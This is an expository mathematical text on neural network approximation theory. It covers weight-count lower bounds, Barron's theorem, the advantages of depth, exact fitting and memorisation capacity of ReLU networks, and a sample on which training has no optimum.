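Most theorems about networks treat weights as real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, so a lower bound on the number of weights needs an assumption that stops one weight from holding unlimited information. In 1989, DeVore, Howard and Micchelli assumed that the weights depend continuously on the target function. For Yarotsky's smooth functions, any method with this property needs at least $c\,\varepsilon^{-d/n}$ weights, which matches the size of his networks up to the logarithmic factor.

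A short proof uses the Borsuk–Ulam theorem from topology. If there are more bumps than weights, the theorem implies that some combination $f$ of bumps, at least one of them at full height, has the same weights as $-f$. The same network then has to approximate both $f$ and $-f$, so its error on one of them is at least the height of a full bump.

Assuming continuity is restrictive, since the best weights can jump as the target varies, even with one hidden layer. Yarotsky therefore proved a second bound that relies on the ReLU instead of continuity. A ReLU network with $W$ weights can produce every pattern of yes-or-no answers on at most about $W^2$ points. If it can approximate all the bump functions, it can produce every pattern on the centres of the bumps, so $W$ is at least of order $\varepsilon^{-d/(2n)}$. For networks whose depth grows no faster than a power of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, the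 lower bound is again of order $\varepsilon^{-d/n}$, up to logarithmic factors.

Deep networks can improve on the exponent $d/n$, toward the limit of $d/(2n)$, if their weights may depend discontinuously on the target function. *Deep Network Approximation for Smooth Functions* (2020) gives a construction with a smaller error than continuously chosen weights allow. For functions of one input with bounded slope, Yarotsky's *Quantified advantage of discontinuous weight selection in approximations with deep neural networks* (2017) proved that the gain is at least a logarithmic factor. In 2018 he showed that the gain is much larger, because deep ReLU networks of fixed width with $W$ weights reach an error of order $W^{-2}$ for these functions, whereas continuously chosen weights allow at best order $W^{-1}$.

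Tailoring the architecture to each target does not remove the curse of dimensionality either. Yarotsky (2016) proved that there is one function that needs at least order $\varepsilon^{-d/(9n)}$ units for arbitrarily small $\varepsilon$, however the ReLU units are arranged.

### Barron's theorem

Lower bounds of this kind concern the worst function in a class. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, found a different class, for which the dimension drops out of the exponent. Write the target as a combination of waves,

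$$f(x) = \int e^{i\omega\cdot x}\,\tilde f(\omega)\,d\omega, \qquad C_f = \int |\omega|\,|\tilde f(\omega)|\,d\omega.$$

Here $\omega$ is a list of $d$ frequencies, $|\omega|$ is its length, and $\tilde f(\omega)$, the Fourier transform of $f$, gives the strength and phase of the wave. The constant $C_f$ is large if the target contains strong, fast waves. Barron proved that for every probability distribution $\mu$ on the ball of radius $r$ and every $m$, some network $N$ with $m$ sigmoidal units satisfies

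$$\int \bigl(f(x) - N(x)\bigr)^2\,d\mu(x) \le \frac{(2rC_f)^2}{m}.$$

The distribution may also put equal mass on each input of a sample. The theorem then bounds the lowest training error at width $m$ for exact values of $f$, however many points the sample has. (For noisy data and fresh inputs, an estimation term comes on top, which Barron treated in a 1994 paper.)

For the bell-shaped function $e^{-|x|^2/2}$, $C_f$ is at most $\sqrt d$. With ten inputs and $r = 1$, a width of 4,000 is enough for a mean squared error of at most 0.01.

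The proof rests on averaging, an idea that Barron credits to Maurey. If $\omega$ is drawn with probability proportional to $|\omega||\tilde f(\omega)|$, then $f(x) - f(0)$ is the average of random waves, each of which depends on $x$ only through $\omega\cdot x$. A wave in one direction is the limit of staircases, and steep sigmoidal units imitate the steps. So, as closely as one likes, $f(x) - f(0)$ is the expected value of a single random unit $G(x)$ that never exceeds $2rC_f$ in size. Draw $m$ such units independently and use their average as the network. At each $x$ the expected squared error is then

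$$\frac{\operatorname{Var} G(x)}{m} \le \frac{(2rC_f)^2}{m}.$$

The bound still holds after averaging over $x$. Since it holds on average over the draws, at least one draw satisfies it. The bound does not depend on the dimension, for the same reason that the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on the number of people asked and hardly at all on the size of the country.

This argument works because the units depend on the target. Polynomials, splines and Fourier series instead use $m$ basis functions fixed beforehand and adjust only their coefficients. Barron proved that for any such basis, some function with $C_f \le C$ has a squared error on the cube of at least order $m^{-2/d}$. Consider $2m$ orthonormal waves, meaning waves at right angles to each other and of length one in the mean-square sense. The squared lengths of their projections onto the span of the $m$ basis functions add up to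 at most $m$, so at least one wave has half or more of its squared length outside the span. There are about $K^d$ waves with frequencies up to $K$, so a $K$ of order $m^{1/d}$ is enough to supply $2m$ of them. The condition $C_f \le C$ limits a wave's amplitude to about $C/K$, which leaves a squared error of order $m^{-2/d}$.

With $d = 10$ inputs, cutting the squared error tenfold takes at most ten times as many units under Barron's bound, but about 100,000 times as many fixed basis functions in the worst case. The two rates are equal at $d = 2$, and networks have the advantage from $d = 3$ onward.

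The main objection to Barron's theorem, which Barron himself raised, is that the constant $C_f$ is an integral over $d$ dimensions and can grow exponentially with $d$, in which case the required width does too. Exponential growth is typical for functions that depend only on the length of $x$, because the integral then contains the $d$-th power of the frequency, though the bell-shaped function is an exception. For a function of a single combination $a\cdot x$ with $|a| = 1$, however, $C_f$ does not depend on $d$, and sums and products of functions with moderate constants often have moderate constants too. The forum post *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* therefore overstates the problem by treating exponential growth as the general rule.

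Barron's theorem is also consistent with the lower bounds for smooth functions. $C_f$ is finite on every bounded region if all partial derivatives up to order $\lfloor d/2\rfloor + 2$ are continuous, which means seven derivatives for 10 inputs and 52 for 100. When the number of derivatives $n$ is close to $d/2$, the number of weights $\varepsilon^{-d/n}$ in Yarotsky's bounds is about $\varepsilon^{-2}$, and Barron's bound gives a width of the same order for a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$. Barron's theorem thus avoids the curse of dimensionality partly by requiring more smoothness as the dimension grows.

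Barron showed that one can add the units one at a time without losing the rate, but he knew of no algorithm proven to find good units in polynomial time.

### What depth adds

Two ReLU units make a tent on $[0,1]$,

$$t(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12),$$

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, fed the tent into itself. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1/2, $t(x)$ goes from 0 to 1, and as $x$ goes on to 1, $t(x)$ comes back. Applying any function to $t(x)$ therefore traces that function's graph once forwards and once backwards. So each composition doubles the number of teeth, and $k$ tents in a row give a sawtooth with $2^{k-1}$ teeth from $2k$ units.

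Each unit in a network with one hidden layer adds at most one kink, so the network needs $2^k - 1$ units to produce the same graph. For $k = 10$ this is 1,023 units, compared with 20 for the deep network, and for $k = 30$ it is more than a billion, compared with 60. In general, adding functions adds their numbers of straight pieces, whereas composing them can multiply those numbers. A ReLU network with $l$ hidden layers of $m$ units has at most $(2m)^l$ pieces.

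Shallow networks can need many more units than deep ones even when they only have to approximate a function. Telgarsky placed $2^k$ evenly spaced points on the interval, with labels alternating between 0 and 1. The sawtooth classifies all of them correctly. For $k = 10$, every network with one hidden layer of up to 64 units misclassifies at least a sixth of the 1,024 points. In *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, Telgarsky (2016) extended the result to every depth. For each $k$, there is a ReLU network with about $2k^3$ layers and $3k^3$ units that differs by at least 1/64 on average over the cube from every ReLU network with at most $k$ layers and $2^k$ units.

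The sawtooth also helps with smooth targets. Yarotsky observed that, with $t_s$ for the tent applied $s$ times,

$$x^2 \approx x - \sum_{s=1}^{q} \frac{t_s(x)}{4^s}$$

with an error of at most $4^{-(q+1)}$ on $[0,1]$. Nine sawtooths bring the error below one in a million, whereas a single hidden layer of ReLU units needs at least 353 units for that. Squaring gives multiplication, through $xy = \tfrac12((x+y)^2 - x^2 - y^2)$, and this is how his networks compute Taylor polynomials.

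Telgarsky's functions are extremely steep, with slope $2^k$. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, showed that depth can also help with functions whose steepness grows only polynomially in the number of inputs $d$. A small network with two hidden layers can approximate some of these functions, while a network with one hidden layer needs width exponential in $d$. All these results concern what a network can express, and training may fail to find the weights.

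### What a count of weights leaves out

The weights in the sawtooth network are no larger than 4, but their effects multiply from layer to layer. Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, measure a network by a norm that includes this compounding. They rescale the layers so that the absolute weights entering each hidden unit after the first layer add up to at most 1, which moves the accumulated scale into the output weights, and then add up the absolute output weights. For ReLU networks with one input, they prove that extra layers reduce the smallest norm needed to represent a function by at most a fixed factor, however many are added. The sawtooth has about $2^k$ kinks, each of which changes the slope by $2^{k+1}$, so its norm is of order $4^k$ at any depth, even though a deeper network can represent it with fewer units.

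With some activation functions, a single large weight can replace many units. In *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) use an activation function that is a triangular wave for positive inputs and $2^t - 1$ for negative ones. Multiplying the input by a large weight fits more waves into the interval without adding units. Their networks have six hidden layers and at most $8d + 27$ nonzero weights, and can approximate every target in the slope-limited class with values between −1 and 1 to any average error $\varepsilon$.

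For ten inputs that is at most 107 weights, compared with $10^{10}$ cells in the grid. But if $T$ is the largest weight, $\ln T$ must grow in proportion to $\varepsilon^{-d}$, so for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the largest weight has on the order of ten billion digits, up to a constant factor that depends on $d$.

For networks of fixed depth and width $m$ with this activation function, the best average error over the class is of order

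$$\bigl[m^2 \ln(e\,m\,T)\bigr]^{-1/d} \quad\text{or}\quad \bigl[m^2 B\bigr]^{-1/d},$$

depending on whether one limits the weights to size $T$ or to $B$ bits each. Since $m^2$ is roughly the number of weights, $m^2B$ is the total number of bits, and the second formula agrees with the count of bump functions above. Li and colleagues prove that no activation function does better for a given number of bits. The curse of dimensionality therefore applies to the total information in the weights, and a count of weights alone can hide it.

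This exchange is not possible with the ReLU, because a ReLU unit has one kink whatever its weights. Even with unlimited weights, ReLU networks of fixed depth have a worst-case error of at least order $[m^2\ln(em)]^{-1/d}$. Barron's rate does not require enormous weights. In his theorem, the absolute values of the output weights sum to at most $2rC_f$. For the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-t})$, scaling the input of each hidden unit by a factor of order $\sqrt m\,\ln m$ is enough to keep the rate.

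## What does it take to fit a finite sample exactly?

Barron's bound on the lowest training error, $(2rC_f)^2/m$, shrinks as the width $m$ grows but never reaches zero. However, one hidden layer of $n$ ReLU units can exactly fit any $n$ points with distinct inputs, even if the outputs follow no pattern.

This is possible because the training error depends on the network only through its $n$ outputs at the sample inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Once the input multipliers and biases of the $m$ hidden units are fixed, those outputs are

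$$N(x_i) = c + \sum_{j=1}^m A_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \sigma(w_j\cdot x_i + b_j).$$

Setting the network's outputs at the sample points equal to the labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$ gives $n$ linear equations for the output weights. If $m = n$ and $A$ is invertible, these equations have a solution for every choice of labels, even with $c = 0$. So it is enough to find $n$ hidden units that make $A$ invertible.

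### One bias before each point

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, constructed a ReLU network with $2n + d$ weights that exactly fits $n$ points with $d$ inputs each.

First, we project the inputs onto a line by choosing a list $a$ of $d$ multipliers and setting $z_i = a\cdot x_i$. Two different inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$ have the same projection only if $a\cdot(x_i - x_j) = 0$, which confines $a$ to a hyperplane through the origin. Finitely many hyperplanes have zero volume, so almost every $a$ keeps all the projected points distinct.

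Next, number the points so that $z_1 < z_2 < \dots < z_n$, and place one bias before each of them:

$$b_1 < z_1 < b_2 < z_2 < \dots < b_n < z_n.$$

The network is $N(x) = \sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a\cdot x - b_j)$. Unit $j$ is zero at the first $j-1$ points and positive at point $j$, so the equations have a triangular form:

$$\begin{aligned} y_1 &= v_1(z_1 - b_1)\\ y_2 &= v_1(z_2 - b_1) + v_2(z_2 - b_2)\\ &\;\;\vdots \end{aligned}$$

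The first equation gives $v_1$, the second then gives $v_2$, and so on. Each step is possible because it divides by a positive number, $z_j - b_j$. Each new unit corrects the output at its own point without changing it at the earlier points, which completes the proof.

The $2n + d$ weights are the $d$ multipliers in $a$, the $n$ biases and the $n$ output weights. The multipliers are counted once because all the units share them. In an ordinary network each unit has its own multipliers, which makes $(d+2)n$ weights, as Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) point out in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*. The image benchmark CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which Zhang and colleagues cropped to 2,352 numbers each. With one label per image, the network with shared multipliers would have 102,352 weights and the ordinary network about 118 million.

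A network with one hidden layer needs almost $n$ ReLU units to fit arbitrary labels on arbitrary distinct inputs. If the inputs lie on a line and the labels alternate between 0 and 1, the network's graph along that line has to turn at least $n-2$ times, and each unit adds at most one turn. Inputs in general position, meaning that no $d+1$ of them lie on a common hyperplane, need far fewer units. Any $d$ of these inputs lie on a hyperplane that misses all the others, so a small group of units can fit $d$ labels at once. In 2020 Bubeck and colleagues proved that $4\lceil n/d\rceil$ ReLU units are enough. For a sample in general position with the dimensions of the CIFAR-10 training set ($n = 50{,}000$, $d = 3{,}072$), that is 68 units.

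### The five points again

The construction also works if each bias sits exactly on the preceding point, because the new unit is still zero there. A constant $c = y_1$ can fit the first point, which saves a unit. For the five points of the sine wave, $c = 0$ and the biases are 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The equations for the other four points are

$$\begin{aligned} \tfrac14 v_1 &= 1\\ \tfrac12 v_1 + \tfrac14 v_2 &= 0\\ \tfrac34 v_1 + \tfrac12 v_2 + \tfrac14 v_3 &= -1\\ v_1 + \tfrac34 v_2 + \tfrac12 v_3 + \tfrac14 v_4 &= 0. \end{aligned}$$

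Solving from the top gives $v_1 = 4$, $v_2 = -8$, $v_3 = 0$ and $v_4 = 8$. This is the same three-unit zigzag as before, with a population error of about 0.023.

Biases halfway between the points, at $-1/8$, $1/8$, $3/8$, $5/8$ and $7/8$, lead to a different exact fit:

$$8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac18) - 24\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac38) + 24\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac58) - 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac78).$$

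This network rises to 2 at $x = 3/8$, where the sine is about 0.71, and falls to $-2$ at $x = 5/8$. Its population error is about 0.35, roughly fifteen times that of the zigzag. The theorem guarantees that both fits exist but gives no basis for choosing between them.

Dividing the size of the labels by the smallest eigenvalue of $A$ does not always bound the output weights. Zhang and colleagues remark that this eigenvalue, which is the smallest diagonal entry of $A$, can be used to bound them. In the second fit, however, the division gives $8\sqrt2 \approx 11$, while the output weights have a combined length (the root of the sum of their squares) of about 36. That kind of bound needs the smallest singular value of $A$, which for a triangular matrix can be much smaller than the smallest eigenvalue. Large weights are also unavoidable when two inputs with different labels are very close together,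 because the network must then be steep between them.

Fitting a kernel method exactly means solving a linear system of the same size, with the similarities $k(x_i, x_j)$ as the matrix. Zhang and colleagues solved one for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. The matrix took up 30 gigabytes of memory, and solving the system on a 24-core workstation fitted every training label exactly in under three minutes.

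### Density implies exact fitting

The triangular system is specific to the ReLU, but the theorems of Cybenko, Hornik and Leshno give the same conclusion for other activation functions. If a class of functions is dense in the continuous functions and contains all sums and constant multiples of its members, it can fit every finite sample with distinct inputs exactly.

To see this, let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be distinct inputs, and represent each function $g$ in the class by its list of values $(g(x_1), \dots, g(x_n))$. Because the class is linear, these lists form a linear subspace of $\mathbb{R}^n$. Let $y_1, \dots, y_n$ be any labels. Some continuous function takes these values at the inputs, and because the class is dense, it has members arbitrarily close to that function. So the subspace contains lists arbitrarily close to $(y_1, \dots, y_n)$. But a subspace smaller than $\mathbb{R}^n$, such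 as a line or a plane in three-dimensional space, is a positive distance from every point outside it. The subspace is therefore all of $\mathbb{R}^n$, and some member of the class fits the labels exactly.

The argument fails in infinite dimensions, where a subspace can be dense without being the whole space. For example, ReLU networks form a dense subspace of the continuous functions on $[0,1]$, but no ReLU network equals the sine wave.

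The class of networks of all widths is linear, so the argument applies to it, but it gives no limit on the width. Petersen and Zech bound the width by choosing the hidden units one at a time. The constant $c$ contributes a column of ones to the matrix, and each hidden unit adds the column of its outputs at the $n$ inputs. As long as the columns do not span $\mathbb{R}^n$, some unit has a column outside their span, because otherwise no network of any width could fit labels outside it. Adding that unit raises the dimension of the span by one, so after $n-1$ units the columns span $\mathbb{R}^n$. Therefore $n-1$ hidden units can fit any $n$ points, for every non-polynomial activation function that Leshno and colleagues allow.

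For some activation functions, randomly chosen units are enough. Yun and colleagues discuss a result by Huang that random sigmoid units give an invertible matrix with probability one. Random ReLU units can fail, because a unit that is zero at every sample input adds nothing to the fit.

Linearity is essential to the proof. Petersen and Zech consider the continuous functions on $[0,1]$ whose value at 0 is rational. These functions are dense, since an arbitrarily small shift can make the value at 0 rational, but none of them passes through the point $(0, \sqrt2)$. The class is closed under addition but not under multiplication by $\sqrt2$, so it is not linear.

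Residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, give a less artificial example. In an idealised version with infinitely many thin layers, the network moves every input along a continuous path, and fitting a sample means steering $n$ starting points to $n$ targets at once with the same controls. The resulting maps do not form a linear class. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Interpolation, Approximation and Controllability of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that for systems of this kind in general, neither property implies the other. If one may also apply any linear map and shift before each layer function and any linear map after it, as in standard residual networks, exact fitting is possible as soon as one layer function is nonlinear. (They require at least two inputs and distinct targets, because the paths never merge.)

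### Exact fitting does not imply density

For networks with one hidden layer, universal approximation and exact fitting of every finite sample both hold if the activation function is not a polynomial, and both fail if it is. For example, with one input and a polynomial activation function of degree $k$, any $k+2$ distinct points can be given labels that no network fits, whatever its width. In general, however, a linear class can fit every finite sample without being dense.

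Consider the polynomials $p$ with $\int_0^1 p(x)\,dx = 0$. They form a linear class. To fit a sample with distinct inputs in $[0,1]$, start with any polynomial that passes through the points and let $I$ be its integral. Then subtract a multiple of

$$q(x) = (x-x_1)^2(x-x_2)^2\cdots(x-x_n)^2.$$

Since $q$ is zero at every sample input, subtracting it changes none of the fitted values. Its integral is positive, so subtracting $I/\!\int_0^1 q$ times $q$ brings the total integral to zero. The class therefore fits every finite sample exactly. But for every $p$ in the class,

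$$\int_0^1 (1 - p)^2\,dx = 1 - 2\int_0^1 p\,dx + \int_0^1 p^2\,dx \ge 1,$$

so none comes closer to the constant function 1 than a mean squared error of 1.

Suppose all five labels in the running example are 1. The polynomial $1 - q/\!\int_0^1 q$ belongs to the class and fits them exactly, but it drops to about $-2.6$ between the outer pairs of inputs. More points would not help, because the class contains a perfect fit to every finite sample of the constant function, and every such fit has a population error of at least 1 when the inputs are uniformly distributed on $[0,1]$.

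### Arbitrary real labels need at least n weights

The construction with $2n + d$ weights is close to the best possible if the labels can be any real numbers. Yang and Yang (2026) give a short proof in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*. For fixed inputs, the map from a ReLU network's $W$ weights to its $n$ outputs is continuous and piecewise polynomial, so its image has dimension at most $W$. If the network can fit every list of labels between two limits, the image contains an $n$-dimensional cube, so $W \ge n$.

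The same limit holds for smooth activation functions, by Sard's theorem. *Memory capacity of two layer neural networks with smooth activations* (2023) uses the theorem to show that when $m(d+2) < n$, the lists of outputs that a network with $m$ hidden units can produce on $n$ given inputs form a set of volume zero in $\mathbb{R}^n$. With probability one, such a network therefore cannot fit randomly drawn real labels exactly. *Interpolation with deep neural networks with non-polynomial activations* (2024) extends this result to deep networks.

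A network can still have far fewer hidden units than sample points. Yun and colleagues proved that two hidden layers of about $2\sqrt n$ ReLU units each can fit any $n$ points with distinct inputs and bounded real labels. For a million points, that is 4,000 hidden units. The connections between the two layers alone have four million weights, though, because each unit in the second layer receives the outputs of all 2,000 units in the first.

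The limit also applies only to exact fits. Let $g$ be a triangular wave that runs back and forth between 0 and 1, and choose numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ such that no combination of them with whole-number coefficients is zero, apart from the trivial one. As a single number $u$ runs over the real line, the list

$$\bigl(g(a_1u), \dots, g(a_nu)\bigr)$$

comes as close as one likes to every point of the cube $[0,1]^n$. With this activation function, one adjustable weight can therefore bring the training error as near to zero as one likes for any labels between 0 and 1. *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy* (2026) uses this fact to fit finite tables with a network of width one and depth two. The list traces a curve, which cannot fill the cube when $n$ is at least 2, so for most labels no value of $u$ gives an exact fit.

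### Packing labels into the bits of the weights

A label from a finite set contains a limited amount of information, and one weight with many digits can hold many such labels. Suppose the inputs are the integers 0 to 7 and the labels are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. The single number

$$u = 0.01101001_2 = 105/256,$$

written here in binary, contains all eight labels. A ramp built from two ReLU units, which is 0 up to $\tfrac12 - \tfrac1{256}$ and 1 from $\tfrac12$ on, returns the first digit $\beta$ of $u$. The number $2u - \beta$ is $u$ with the first digit removed, so repeating the step produces the digits $\beta_0, \beta_1, \dots, \beta_7$ one after another.

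To return only the digit that belongs to the input $x$, the network also computes a tent $h_k(x)$ that is 1 at $x = k$ and 0 at the other integers. The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta_k + h_k(x) - 1)$ then equals $\beta_k$ at $x = k$ and 0 at the other integers, so summing these units over all $k$ gives the correct label.

Storing all $n$ labels as digits of a single number does not by itself reduce the number of weights, because reading $n$ digits takes $n$ steps and each step has its own weights. To use fewer weights, the network divides the sorted sample into $n/S$ blocks of $S$ points and stores one number per block. A piecewise linear function with about two kinks per block looks up the number for the block that contains $x$, and the same $S$ digit-reading steps then work for every block. The number of weights is of order $n/S + S$, which is smallest at $S = \sqrt n$. A million labels then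 need on the order of 2,000 weights.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, extended this idea to general inputs. Their points have $C$ possible labels, lie in a ball, and are at least $\delta$ apart. The first part of the network projects the inputs to a line and stretches it until neighbouring points are at least 2 apart, so that rounding down gives each point a different integer. For each block of points, the network stores two numbers, one listing the points' integers and one listing their labels. At every step, the network extracts one integer and one label, and passes the label on if the integer matches that of the input $x$. If $1/\delta$ and $C$ grow no faster than a power of $n$, and $d$ is at most of order $\sqrt n$, then for every such sample, some network of width 12 with order $\sqrt{n\log n}$ weights fits it exactly.

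No ReLU network can do much better because, as in Yarotsky's second lower bound, $W$ weights can produce all yes-or-no patterns on at most about $W^2$ points. This is a bound on the VC dimension. As Yun and colleagues explain, the VC dimension is the largest $n$ for which a network can produce all patterns on some set of $n$ inputs, whereas the memorisation capacity is the largest $n$ for which it can fit all labels on every set of $n$ distinct inputs. Vardi and colleagues showed that for separated points, this stronger requirement increases the number of weights by at most a logarithmic factor.

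These networks need very precise weights. For points in the unit ball, the projected integers can be as large as $10n^2\sqrt{\pi d}/\delta$. With a million points, ten inputs and a separation of 0.01, each integer takes up to 53 binary digits, so a block of 1,000 points needs a weight with up to 53,000 binary digits. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, so it can store the integer for only one point.

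Vardi and colleagues proved that this precision is unavoidable. By the counting argument used for the bumps, a network that can fit any of the $2^n$ possible lists of binary labels for $n$ points must have $W$ weights of $B$ bits with $WB \ge n$. With 32-bit weights, a million binary labels need at least 31,250 weights. If the points are separated, on the order of $n/B$ weights are enough, up to logarithmic factors, for any $B$ up to about $\sqrt n$. At ordinary precision, the number of weights needed therefore grows in proportion to $n$.

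Yang and Yang made the balance between width and depth adjustable by letting the reader extract several points at each step. For a fixed number of inputs, their networks have width $m$ and depth $L$ with

$$m^2L^2\ln m \le K\,n\,\bigl(\ln(1/\delta) + \ln C\bigr)$$

for some constant $K$. A fully connected network has about $m^2L$ weights, so at this size it needs on the order of $n/L$ of them, up to logarithmic factors. Ten times the depth means about a tenth of the weights, until the depth reaches order $\sqrt n$.

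### Points that are very close together

Without a minimum separation between inputs, packing does not reduce the order of the number of weights, even for two labels. In 1997 Eduardo Sontag proved that for every ReLU architecture with fewer than $(n-1)/2$ weights, there are $n$ distinct inputs with binary labels that it cannot fit. Siegel (2024), in *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, determined how close the inputs must be before a network needs on the order of $n$ weights. If a ReLU architecture can fit every binary labeling of every set of $n$ inputs in the unit ball with separation $\delta$, and $\delta < e^{-cn}$ for a certain constant $c$, then it has at least $n/6$ weights.

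His proof counts sign patterns on a grid of $T$ evenly spaced points. For any choice of $n/2$ pairs of neighbouring grid points, the network must be able to give a positive output at the left point of each pair and a negative one at the right. There are roughly $T^{n/2}$ such choices, up to factors that do not depend on $T$. A ReLU network of a given architecture changes sign only a limited number of times along the line, so each sign pattern works for only a limited number of choices, and the network must be able to produce very many patterns. But by a theorem of Warren, the number of patterns that $W$ weights can produce grows only about as fast as $T^W$. When $T$ is exponentially large in $n$, the powers of $T$ dominate the other factors, so $W$ must be at least a fixed fraction of $n$.

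In terms of packing, points that are exponentially close need on the order of $n$ digits each to tell them apart. Yang and Yang's lower bound shows how the requirement changes between the two cases. With width $m$ and depth $L$, fitting every sample with separation $\delta$ and $C$ labels requires

$$m^2L \ge K'\min\bigl\{n,\ \ln(1/\delta) + \sqrt{n\ln C}\bigr\}$$

for some constant $K'$. The separation starts to matter when $\ln(1/\delta)$ exceeds about $\sqrt n$. For a million points, that means a separation of about $e^{-1000}$, which is smaller than any positive number in the 64-bit format. So for data stored in ordinary formats, the limited precision of the weights matters far more than the separation of the points.

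### Repeated inputs with different labels

All of these constructions assume distinct inputs. If the same input appears twice with different labels, like the coffee with two ratings, no function fits both, so the training error has a positive lower bound at every width.

The infimum is easy to calculate when the network is wide enough. Let $\bar y_i$ be the average label of all sample points whose input is $x_i$. A network gives all of these points the same output, and the sum of squared errors over them is smallest when that output is their average. So for every network,

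$$\hat R(N) \ge \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - \bar y_i)^2.$$

If each input is listed once with its average label, the inputs in the new sample are distinct, so a wide enough network can fit it exactly. That network attains the bound.

If the running example has a sixth point $(1/4, 0)$ besides $(1/4, 1)$, the best output at $x = 1/4$ is 1/2. The two errors there contribute 1/4 each to the sum, so the lowest training error is 1/12, or about 0.083. Four ReLU units reach it:

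$$2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac14) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12) + 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac34).$$

Large data sets do contain conflicting labels. Yun and colleagues calculated that three hidden layers of 2,000, 2,000 and 4,000 ReLU units are enough to fit ImageNet, a benchmark of over a million labelled images, but only after leaving out the images with inconsistent labels.

The architecture can also make different inputs equivalent. A translation-invariant convolutional network gives an image and a shifted copy of it the same output, so it cannot fit different labels for the two, whatever its size. If the labels agree, a network that fits the image also fits the copy. *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (2026) therefore counts inputs that are translations of each other as one when measuring the size of a sample.

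## Can the smallest possible training error always be reached?

A wide enough network can fit any sample with distinct inputs exactly, so its minimum training error is zero. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) proves this for ReLU networks with any number of hidden layers and outputs, as long as each hidden layer may have as many units as the sample has points. The training error of a smaller network may have an infimum that no weights reach.

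For a network with one output, the outputs at the $n$ sample inputs form a point in $n$-dimensional space. The points for all possible weights make up the output set, and training searches this set for the point nearest to the labels. There may be no nearest point if the set is not closed, which means that some sequence of its points converges to a point outside it. For example, the interval $0 < t \le 1$ contains 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on but not their limit 0, so it has no point nearest to −1.

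The output set has a nearest point to every list of labels exactly when the set is closed. For any labels, some sequence of points in the set has distances to the labels that approach the infimum. This sequence is bounded, so a subsequence converges. If the set is closed, the limit lies in it, at the smallest distance. If the set is not closed, it has a limit point outside it. When the labels are that point, the infimum is zero, but no weights reach it. Le, Riccietti and Gribonval (2023), in *Does a sparse ReLU network training problem always admit an optimum?*, prove this equivalence for the squared error and similar losses.

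### Six points in the plane

Lim, Michałek and Qi constructed a sample for which a small ReLU network has no best weights. The network has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. For $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ let $\theta_k$ be the weights of the network

$$\begin{aligned} h_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(-x_1 + (2k+1)\,x_2\bigr), & N_1 &= h_1 - 2h_2,\\ h_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(x_1 + (k-1)\,x_2\bigr), & N_2 &= \tfrac1k\,h_2, \end{aligned}$$

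with all biases equal to zero. On the six points it gives:

| Input | Label | Hidden units | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (−2, 0) | (0, 1) | (−2, 1/k) | 1/k² |
| (2, 0) | (−4, 0) | (0, 2) | (−4, 2/k) | 4/k² |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (2k, k) | (0, 1) | 0 |

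The summed squared error is $5/k^2$, and the largest weight is $2k+1$. At $k = 10$ these are 0.05 and 21, and at $k = 100$ they are 0.0005 and 201. The error approaches zero as $k$ grows, so its infimum is zero.

On the horizontal axis, the first output has to fall with slope −1 up to 0 and slope −2 after it, which takes both hidden units. The second output has to be 0 on the axis and 1 at (1, 1). Setting the second output to $h_2/k$ for a large $k$ keeps it close to 0 on the axis, and making $h_2$ as large as $k$ at (1, 1) brings it to 1 there.

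No weights bring the error to zero. Suppose that some did. The labels (2, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1) do not lie on one line, so the output layer cannot flatten the plane of hidden values onto a line, and is therefore invertible. The first five labels are 2, 1, 0, −2 and −4 times the vector (1, 0). Undoing the output layer, the hidden values at these points must be

$$p + 2u,\quad p + u,\quad p,\quad p - 2u,\quad p - 4u$$

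for some point $p$ and some nonzero vector $u$. Pick a hidden unit $j$ for which the component $u_j$ is not zero. Its value changes between the first two points and again between the last two, so it is positive at one of the first two and at one of the last two. A ReLU unit is positive on one side of a line and zero on the other, so this unit is also positive at the second, third and fourth points. There it is linear, and the inputs are evenly spaced, so its two steps must be equal. But the steps are $-u_j$ and $-2u_j$, which is a contradiction. (Lim and colleagues reach the same contradiction by going through the four quadrants of the plane of hidden values.)

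A third hidden unit removes the problem. With $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)$, $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, the outputs $h_1 - 2h_2 + 2h_3$ and $h_3$ fit all six points exactly, and no weight is larger than 2.

### Why the weights must diverge

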